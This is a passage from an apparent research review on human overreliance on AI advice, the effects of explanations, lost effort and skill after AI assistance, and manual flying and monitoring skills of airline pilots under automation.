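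The harm fell mainly on students who were initially right. Before seeing a wrong suggestion, they gave the correct diagnosis about 80% of the time. This fell to 35.7% after a wrong suggestion without an explanation and to 21.3% after one with an explanation. The wrong suggestion alone lowered accuracy by about 44 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 14.

An average can easily hide this pattern. Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time, that people accept a share *a* of its right advice and that they reject a share *r* of its wrong advice. Then

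accuracy = 0.75*a* + 0.25*r*

If people accept both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, *a* rises by 10 points and *r* falls by 10. Accuracy rises by 5 points, although people are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw explanations accepted 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% for people who did not. The two groups rejected 37.7% and 40.0% of the wrong advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations raised accuracy, mainly because people accepted more of the AI's advice. Even the group that saw the most information got only 66.9% of its decisions right, while accepting every suggestion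 would have got 75% right.

Some participants also saw the separate verdicts the AI had reached from the photographs and from the car's specifications. Although this showed them more of how the system worked, they rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% among participants who did not see the separate verdicts. They seem to have taken agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, but the experiment was designed so that the AI was right just as often when the verdicts disagreed.

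In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could rarely check an answer by solving the problem themselves. The 125 participants had finished high school and judged an AI's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

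| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The text the AI generated while working on the problem | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the AI's working and the one-sided arguments persuaded people without informing them, but their results are more favorable to explanations than that conclusion suggests. Showing the full working raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Misplaced trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, since 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

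Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a much larger trial.

Explanations don't always make people more accepting of AI advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no significant difference in overreliance between people who saw no explanation and those who saw either of two kinds, although people rated the explanations as more helpful than none. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with an AI's written reasoning and trusted it found fewer of the errors in it. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, because people who miss an error have less reason to distrust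 the reasoning.

### When reasons make an answer cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for these disappointing results. In most experiments, they argue, checking the AI's explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, so people have little reason to check it. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

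They tested this in five studies with a total of 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some people saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

In small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), people followed wrong suggestions about equally often with and without the path. In large mazes (50 by 50), the path reduced overreliance. This fits the theory, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is far less work than solving a large maze, while a small maze is easy to solve anyway. Among people who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. In the later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they took less effort to follow, and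 overreliance also fell when correct answers earned more money. The incentive calculation predicts that people will check more when they earn more for it, and the fact that they did so means their earlier failure to check cannot have been due entirely to lost skill.

The large-maze results are the clearest experimental evidence that opacity can reduce checking. People given only a suggestion needed a long search to check it, and more of them let errors through. But when the AI was wrong, the path it showed visibly crossed a wall, and few explanations reveal their errors so plainly. The medical students had no such shortcut, because a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis has no comparable visible flaw. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and both fit Fok's argument about verification.

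### Feeling in charge of the decision

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) found that students felt slightly less autonomy when an AI gave reasons for its recommendations. Self-determination theory would suggest the opposite, that opaque advice might discourage people by making decisions feel less like their own. The researchers gave 557 undergraduates, mostly business students, ten scenarios about decisions such as hiring and budgeting, each with an AI recommendation. Half of the students saw only a brief recommendation, and the others saw one with six to eight bullet points of reasons. Those who saw the reasons rated their autonomy at 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.84 for the others, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations.

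A long list of reasons may make people feel that the AI has already done the thinking and that they need only approve the result. However, the students were rating how they would feel about a hypothetical decision. The two groups also reported similar feelings about working with AI afterwards. Among students who were especially open to new experiences, reasons were associated with slightly higher autonomy (3.95 compared with 3.89). A difference of a tenth of a point is too small to conclude that reasons generally harm autonomy, but the result does not support the idea that withholding them harms it.

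In the exercise experiment, where people did make decisions, how autonomous they felt depended on how the AI presented its reasons. People who saw a contrastive explanation before deciding felt as autonomous as people with no AI. People felt less autonomous if they saw a one-sided explanation, or if they answered first and the AI then compared their answer unfavourably with its own suggestion. All three AI groups got reasons, so opacity cannot explain the differences between them. Buçinca and colleagues think that seeing two options encourages people to weigh them, while seeing only one makes people more passive.

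In the same experiment, people's feelings were at most weakly related to their performance. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Those who felt more autonomous followed wrong suggestions slightly less often (*r* = −0.15), but they were also slightly less accurate overall (*r* = −0.15). Ratings of mental demand did not differ between the groups, including the one without AI. If the AI's help led people to make less effort, they either did not notice or did not report it.

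Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, more directly compared engagement with AI advice with and without explanations. They asked 108 people 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes. People answered each question alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, then after receiving one of six kinds of further support. Written explanations increased measured engagement (*p* = 0.049), as did showing confidence levels (*p* = 0.001), but visual explanations did not (*p* = 0.776). Only 18 people received each kind of support. They always received it after seeing the AI's answer without support, so some of the increase may have come from seeing the question again.

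### Opacity or the ready-made answer

None of these experiments has both a group that got unexplained advice and an unaided test afterwards.

| Experiment | How often the AI was right | Some people got advice without reasons | Unaided test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajos and Mamykina | 100% | No | Yes |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 71% | No | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues | 84% on reviews, 65% on logic | Yes, with a confidence score | No |
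| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 80% in most studies | Yes | No |
| Khanna and colleagues | 73% | Yes | No |
| Mishra and colleagues | 75% | Yes | No |
| Palod and colleagues | 50% | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 78% | Yes | No |

The extra loss of skill due to opacity, the term *d* in the equation for unaided performance, therefore remains unmeasured even over a single session. The indirect evidence suggests that being given an answer hinders learning more than opacity does. People learned nothing extra from a clear reason when it came with a recommendation, but they did learn when they had to draw the conclusion themselves. However, the contrastive explanations show that people can learn from advice that includes an answer if the reasons address their own thinking. Simply making a system transparent would not ensure that its explanations do this.

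When the AI is wrong, much of the harm also seems to come from giving people a ready-made answer. In the diabetes experiment, people had answered 203 questions correctly before seeing a wrong, unexplained suggestion, and they then changed 94 of those answers to wrong ones. The medical students moved even further. Adding an explanation made the students' judgements worse, which suggests that opacity was not the main reason. Opacity matters more when an explanation would have let people see the error at a glance, as in the large mazes.

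The two kinds of harm need different remedies. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, divides methods of reducing overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. The results on learning support the first approach. An AI that gave a doctor relevant findings without a diagnosis would leave the doctor to work out the diagnosis, even if nobody could follow how the AI had selected the findings.

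It is uncertain how far these findings apply to professionals. Most sessions lasted six to 20 minutes, too short for anyone to lose an established skill. Most people who took the unaided tests were laypeople with little skill to lose, so their results are more relevant to never-skilling than to deskilling. An experienced doctor might get more out of an explanation, or might ignore it. The medical students were the closest to professionals, but nobody tested their unaided performance afterwards.

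The AI systems also differed from many that people oversee at work. Researchers often simulated them or selected their answers to control their error rate, which was between 20% and 50% in most of the experiments. People overseeing a system that is rarely wrong may not read its explanations at all.

A longer experiment with professionals would be expensive, but Buçinca and colleagues could have closed part of the gap cheaply by adding a group of about 125 people who got exercise suggestions without reasons. That would have supplied the missing comparison, at least for what people learn in 15 minutes.

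## Experiments on effort and motivation after AI help

How often people accept wrong advice is a poor measure of how hard they tried. Other experiments measure effort and motivation more directly by counting how often people give up, asking how bored they feel, or recording how much of a file they read.

To oversee an AI system well, a person must be motivated both to supervise it while it is running and to do the task themselves when it fails. A doctor may enjoy searching for adenomas but still find it tedious to look properly at the hundredth box the system has drawn that day. Most experiments measure only the motivation to do a task.

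### Giving up after the AI has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Some could use a GPT-5 chatbot on the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get it immediately. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

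Each problem had a skip button. Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay did not depend on their results, so skipping gained them nothing except time. The researchers therefore treat skipping as a decision not to try, and use it to measure persistence. They consider this measure independent of ability, which goes a little too far, because someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has more reason to skip than someone who finds it easy.

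| Trial | People analysed (AI / no AI) | Solved unaided after AI help | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 308 / 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 85 / 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, in order to remove people who could not do fractions at all, but participants with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group.

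The second trial fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and excluding people who got none of them right. Each group then lost about 12% of its members. The comparison group also had a sidebar, containing worked answers to the three easy problems, which disappeared when the chatbot did. With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (*p* = 0.019). The gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3, and the 3-point gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24).

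The third trial used reading questions from practice material for an American college entrance exam. Participants answered five questions with or without the chatbot, then three alone. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. The AI group's skip rate was 8% and the other group's was 1%. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.008), but it amounts to about 20 skips by the AI group and a handful by the other. When the researchers removed the two lowest-scoring AI users, the AI group's rate fell to 6%, which was still significantly higher than the other group's.

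The evidence for lower unaided performance is stronger than the evidence for lower persistence, although the two overlap because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In both fraction trials, about half of the gap in problems solved came from extra skips and the rest from extra wrong answers. The wrong answers may reflect missed practice, because people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems, including one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. These short trials are therefore better evidence that people who used AI missed practice than that they lost skills they already had.

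The researchers suggest that the skipping happened because instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and because people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. A simpler possible explanation is that participants were annoyed at losing a very good tool, while the comparison group lost only a panel of worked examples. Annoyance might pass within the hour, but the test came immediately, so the trials cannot show how long the effect lasts.

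Neither explanation involves opacity. Participants could ask the chatbot to explain as much or as little as they liked, so the trials did not control how opaque its advice was.

### Asking for answers or for hints

After the second trial's unaided test, the researchers asked the AI group how they had mainly used the chatbot. The differences were large.

| Reported use of the chatbot | People | Solved unaided | Skipped |
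|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers directly | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group without a chatbot | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Only the people who asked for answers did worse than the comparison group. If asking for answers was the cause, an AI that gave hints could avoid most of the harm. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so impatience could explain the result instead. Someone in a hurry to finish and collect the fee would tend to ask for answers and, once the chatbot was gone, to skip questions.

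The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so a large difference in initial ability is unlikely. But the pretest had only three easy problems, which cannot show who will persist with hard ones. The people who never used the chatbot solved 89% of the test problems, while the comparison group solved 77%. Since they didn't use the chatbot, it cannot have taught them anything. Unless the gap was due to chance, they differed from the start in some way that the pretest did not detect, and the people who asked for hints may have differed too. The researchers say that these results are not necessarily causal.

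A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning some people to a chatbot that gives only hints. The paper cites a similar 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it, and a version designed to act as a tutor partly reduced the harm.

### Boredom on the next task

*Research* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises for managers a study published in *Scientific Reports*, according to Braun's *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (2025). In four experiments with more than 3,500 participants, people did a common work task, such as writing a Facebook post or an email, with or without generative AI, then did a different task without it. The researchers also asked participants how they felt.

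AI improved people's work on the first task. Performance reviews, for example, became longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people who had used AI moved on to the second task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint of *Research*. People who had worked without AI felt much the same throughout. Shen and Tamkin (2026) report in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that the improvement in performance did not carry over to the later, unaided work.

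The second task differed from the first, so missed practice is unlikely to explain the drop in motivation. Liu and colleagues think AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating, and that working alone then feels dull by contrast. Participants also reported less control over their work while using AI. When they went back to working alone, their sense of control returned but their interest fell. On a simple reading of self-determination theory, regaining autonomy should have made them more motivated.

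The article advises companies to make AI collaboration transparent, in the sense of telling employees that the AI is assisting them and not replacing them. It describes no comparison between AI help with and without reasons. It also concerns motivation for other tasks, so it does not show whether the same people would have checked an AI's work less carefully.

Some studies have found the opposite effect on motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites an experiment in which Iranian students of English who had ChatGPT-assisted lessons wrote more accurately and were more motivated than a comparison group. It also cites an eight-week programme in China in which Duolingo and similar tools raised language learners' motivation, partly by giving them a greater sense of control. Both these results and those of Liu and colleagues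 could easily be true, because these students were taking courses built around the tools, whereas Liu and colleagues measured how people felt after they stopped using the tool.

How people use AI may also matter. According to Penn State, a study of about 270 professionals found that copying and pasting AI responses could make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* concludes that a passive role in the early stages of creative work can lower satisfaction and quality. Passive use differs from opacity, since people can also paste in a fully explained answer.

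### Learning a programming library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin's experiment tested whether people learn less at work when an AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

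The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a large part of supervising an AI programmer. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one for those with it, and had to fix them themselves. Since nobody knew Trio beforehand, the result is a small-scale example of never-skilling.

Both groups reported enjoying the task, but in comments afterwards some people in the AI group said they felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked. These comments are weak evidence because only a quarter of participants left any. They suggest, though, that people can put less effort into a task without enjoying it less, so enjoyment ratings may miss a loss of effort.

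Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
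| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

As with the hints, people chose their own approach, and the groups were tiny. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code took the longest and learned the least. If that pattern is real, time spent on a task is a poor measure of the effort that builds skill. Typing out the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it but didn't noticeably improve quiz scores.

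The experiment did not vary opacity, but everyone in the AI group could ask for an explanation. Of the 25 whose recordings were available, 21 did so at least once. The AI group still learned less on average than people with no AI, so having explanations on request was evidently not enough to protect learning. The people who used explanations the most may have learned more as a result.

In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. The fraction trials mainly relied on asking participants not to use other tools, and marked decimal answers wrong to discourage calculators. Some participants recorded as working unaided in those trials may therefore have had help.

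### Work labelled as AI-made

People may also contribute less simply because they believe a machine has done the creative part. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested this on nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants all rated the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI marketing software had. They also rated how meaningful the task was before and after, and at the end they could propose a slogan of their own.

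The AI label lowered the task's perceived meaning by only 0.07 standard deviations but had a larger effect on effort. About 26% of participants proposed a slogan, and the label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the average. The researchers' own summary for Brookings, *When people think AI did the creative work*, describes the effects as similar in both countries, but the paper attributes the drop in effort mainly to the Dutch sample. The paper also cites an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025) in which an AI label increased effort, measured by whether people continued a reading task. A label may therefore affect willingness to continue a task differently from willingness to offer an idea.

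Participants also trusted the AI less than the professional and rated its slogans as less creative and persuasive. Someone who thinks the slogans are poor has more reason to suggest a better one, yet fewer people did. Distrust therefore doesn't always lead people to do more themselves. The experiment measured people's ratings but not how closely they examined the slogans, so it doesn't show whether distrust made them more careful.

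The experiment did not vary opacity, since nobody saw the reasoning behind any slogan. Participants may have assumed that software's choices were harder to understand than a professional's, but the main effects would look the same if they felt only that an AI did not need their ideas.

### Overseers with only one option

Judging slogans resembles oversight, but participants had no system to control. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring the motivation to supervise. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Towards the end of each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had seven seconds to choose among six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately.

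In three of the four groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it did not recommend, leaving one, two or four to choose from. The fourth group could choose any of the six. In each of the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and it was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

People with one option decided faster and more accurately than the others, which is unsurprising because the AI's advice was never wrong in the first nine videos. They also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and these differences grew over the session. After the ninth decision, the researchers' statistical model estimated an average rating for meaning of about 4.7 on a seven-point scale for people with one option, and between 5.2 and 5.4 for the other groups. Having two options avoided most of the loss. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues found that people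 felt more autonomous when an AI compared two options before they decided.

The groups did not differ in task motivation, but the researchers measured it by asking whether people had fun, and an overseer can be determined to catch errors without having fun. People who reported more motivation took slightly longer to decide but were no more accurate.

Among people who had a real choice, those who felt more autonomous chose the right action more often, by about 5 percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Participants learned after every decision whether the drone had survived, so success may have made them feel more autonomous, rather than autonomy improving their decisions.

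Faas and colleagues varied people's power to disagree with the AI, which Sterz and colleagues would call causal power. An overseer who can press only one button has almost no causal power, even if the AI clearly explains its choice. The study did not vary opacity, because the AI never gave reasons for greying out an action. Faas and colleagues also warn that if a little choice is enough to keep people feeling autonomous, employers could give them choices that make no practical difference.

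### Recruiters check a better AI less

Recording how much people look at before they accept the AI's advice is a more direct measure of their will to supervise. Dell'Acqua did this with 181 professional recruiters in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to pick out the applicants with strong mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a correct answer.

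Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone, then eight with the AI's advice and feedback on each decision, and finally 32 without feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20. Recruiters had to click a button to read each section of an application, such as the applicant's education, so the website could record how much they read and for how long.

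Recruiters given a better AI judged applicants less accurately than those given a worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on each application, made more effort and were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically. They also got better at working with it over time.

Dell'Acqua's model goes a step beyond the earlier incentive calculation: when people check a better AI less, their final decisions can get worse. The AI gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the share of applicants who are good and *a* is the AI's precision, the probability that a given applicant is good is

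*P* = *p* *s*^(*a*−1) / [*p* *s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

The recruiter can find out for certain by making an effort of size *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. The effort is worthwhile only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, because outside that range the AI's score already makes the answer clear enough.

Suppose half of the applicants are good, the cost of effort is 0.1 and the AI gives an applicant a score of 0.7. If *a* is 2, *P* is 0.7, so the recruiter investigates and makes the right decision. If *a* is 4, *P* rises to about 0.93, so the recruiter accepts the applicant without investigating and is wrong about 7% of the time. The more precise AI has made the final decision less accurate. This result assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which no real recruiter could count on, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension remains when effort only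 improves the odds of a right decision.

The experiment varied the AI's accuracy but not how much of its reasoning recruiters could see. It therefore supports the idea that high reliability makes recruiters check less carefully, but it provides no evidence about opacity. Researchers could test opacity on the same website by keeping the AI's accuracy at 85%, showing its reasons to half of the recruiters and comparing how much each group read.

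Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They were better at thinking for themselves and improving on the AI's advice, which helped when the AI was often wrong. With the better AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. When the AI was perfect, using their own judgement could only introduce mistakes.

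## Tests of working pilots and clinicians

A professional who fails to correct a system's mistake may have lost the skill to notice it, been thinking about something else, or had doubts and deferred to the system anyway. Researchers test skill by switching the system off, attention by observing people while it runs normally, and deference by making it give wrong advice. Most tests of skill and attention have used airline pilots, and most tests of deference have used doctors.

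### Flying without the computers

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and a flight management computer steers the plane along a route that the pilots have entered. Pilots who fly by hand can still use a flight director, a display that shows them which way to move the controls. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well 16 US airline pilots managed without these aids in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours.

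All 16 pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Eleven flew at least sometimes with only the autopilot off. None practised navigating by radio beacons, the method that the flight management computer replaced.

| Task | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an arrival by hand, without a flight director | Off course | 1 of 48 (2%) |
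| | More than 10 knots from the assigned speed | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| | More than 300 feet from the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Navigating by radio beacons | Could not tune the beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| | Did not set the final course printed on the chart | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| | Went below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| | Misjudged the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
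| | Flew the wrong heading after breaking it off | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Diagnosing a faulty instrument | Did not diagnose a lagging altimeter | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| | Did not diagnose a skewed heading indicator | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| | Did not diagnose false airspeed readings | 1 of 16 (6%) |

Pilots had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well. During the arrival, they missed 13 of 144 assignments when flying by hand without the flight director and 5 of 144 with the autopilot on, and the researchers found no significant differences. Pilots did worst at controlling speed while breaking off a landing and climbing away, which was the busiest phase. According to the paper's table, they missed 38% of speed assignments in this phase without the flight director and 6% with it, although the paper's text reverses the two figures.

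The pilots did much worse at navigation, and only one completed the exercise without an error. The serious errors came from losing track of where the plane was and what had to happen next, not from the old equipment, which all but one pilot could tune. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

In the tests with faulty instruments, the researchers secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such failures. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit, and 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots slowed down until they set off the stall warning, and half of the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised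 dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest.

This pattern matches what research on skill retention predicts, that judgement and diagnosis fade before physical skills. It also matches a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues cite. People who stopped flying for four months largely kept their control of the aircraft but got significantly worse at procedures.

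Differences in practice could explain part of the result, because most of the pilots sometimes flew by hand and none navigated by beacon. But they can't explain all of it, since the pilots did reasonably well at flying without the flight director, which hardly any of them practised. A bigger limitation is that nobody had tested the same pilots before they began using automation, so the study shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined.

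### Recent practice and precision

Other researchers have found clearer signs of decline in hand-flying itself. In the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. Each flew an approach by hand with one engine shut down, then had to break it off because cloud hid the runway. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak, although none had failed the licence check they had just taken.

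The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month, which ranged from zero to ten, predicted some measures of performance, but total flying hours predicted none. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand held a steadier speed (the correlation with variation in speed was −0.44). Ebbatson examined more than 70 measures, so some of the weaker correlations may be due to chance, but this one is unlikely to be (*p* = 0.001).

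Ebbatson's pilots mostly flew short routes, with several flights a day. Long-haul pilots get far less practice. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared 126 randomly selected short-haul and long-haul pilots. In the previous 30 days, the short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each and the long-haul pilots two or three. All flew an approach to Munich without an autopilot or flight director. The long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school.

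*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) presents the same data in more detail. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, where the rules for a stable approach are strictest, short-haul pilots typically strayed 0.12 to 0.15 dots to the side of the ideal path and long-haul pilots 0.24 to 0.28. A dot is a unit on the cockpit display, and pilots must stay within one dot to meet licensing standards. The long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far but, on average, stayed comfortably within the limit.

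*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), by the same research group, found that seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits at least once, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours as the first officers.

Aircraft type may confound both comparisons. Long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340 and short-haul pilots an A320, which weighs less than a quarter as much. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that pilots may not be able to fly them in the same way. Ebbatson's study avoids this problem because every pilot flew the same type, and it also found that recent practice mattered.

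Casner and colleagues found hand-flying largely intact, but most of the apparent conflict with these results comes from how the researchers measured errors. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, such as a needle at the edge of its scale. A pilot who was twice as far from the ideal path as a well-practised colleague would usually have passed their test. Casner and colleagues also describe the pilots' hand-flying as rusty, and cite Ebbatson's research for the same conclusion.

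Recruitment may also have contributed. Casner and colleagues used volunteers. Haslbeck's group suspected that skilled pilots were more likely to volunteer, so it had the airline assign pilots at random. Casner and colleagues also tested only 16 pilots, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of practice.

Pilots seem to know that their skills are fading, but not by how much. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought automation had worsened their hand-flying. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck's group, these pilots had overrated their own skills.

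Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the software that airlines use to monitor flights. Their manual skills could therefore decline even if they understood every decision the autopilot made.

### Minds wander when the flight goes well

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked their 16 pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7% when flying by hand without it.

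Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when their airspeed readings were false (*r* = 0.76). They did not make more hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose practice at navigating, which would gradually erode their skill. But distractible people may be worse at navigation even without years of automation. The sample is also so small that the true correlation between mind wandering and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

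More automation does not necessarily make people daydream more. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 pilots fly an arrival into New York and choose how much of the descent to automate. The computer decided when to start descending at the higher level of automation, but the pilots worked this out themselves at the lower level.

| Pilots' thoughts | Lower automation | Higher automation |
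|---|---|---|
| The task at hand | 50% | 27% |
| The flight more generally, such as planning ahead | 29% | 56% |
| Something unrelated to the flight | 21% | 18% |

The pilots who automated more spent the time they saved thinking about the flight, as designers hope. Thoughts unrelated to the flight depended instead on how well the pilots were doing. These made up 21% of thoughts when the pilots were meeting their assigned altitudes and speeds, at either level of automation, and 7% when they were missing them. The comparison between levels is weak because the pilots chose the level themselves and used the lower one for only 24 of the 144 answers. But the higher share of unrelated thoughts when the flight was going well fits the idea that people attend less to a system that seems to be working.

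Supervising is even harder when someone else is flying. Airline crews divide the work between a pilot who flies and a pilot who monitors, and the monitoring pilot must call out certain altitudes as the plane approaches or leaves them. Airlines introduced these roles after a 1972 crash in which a crew preoccupied with a warning light didn't notice that the plane was descending. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) had the same 16 pilots who took the flying tests act as monitors. They missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made them all. When the researchers asked, the pilots reported unrelated thoughts 36% of the time.

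Competing tasks caused many of the missed callouts. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they had nothing else to do, but only 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. Daydreaming was less harmful when pilots could choose when to do it. The final approach had natural lulls, and pilots mostly let their minds wander when no callout was due. The earlier arrival phase had no lulls, but their minds still wandered and they missed callouts.

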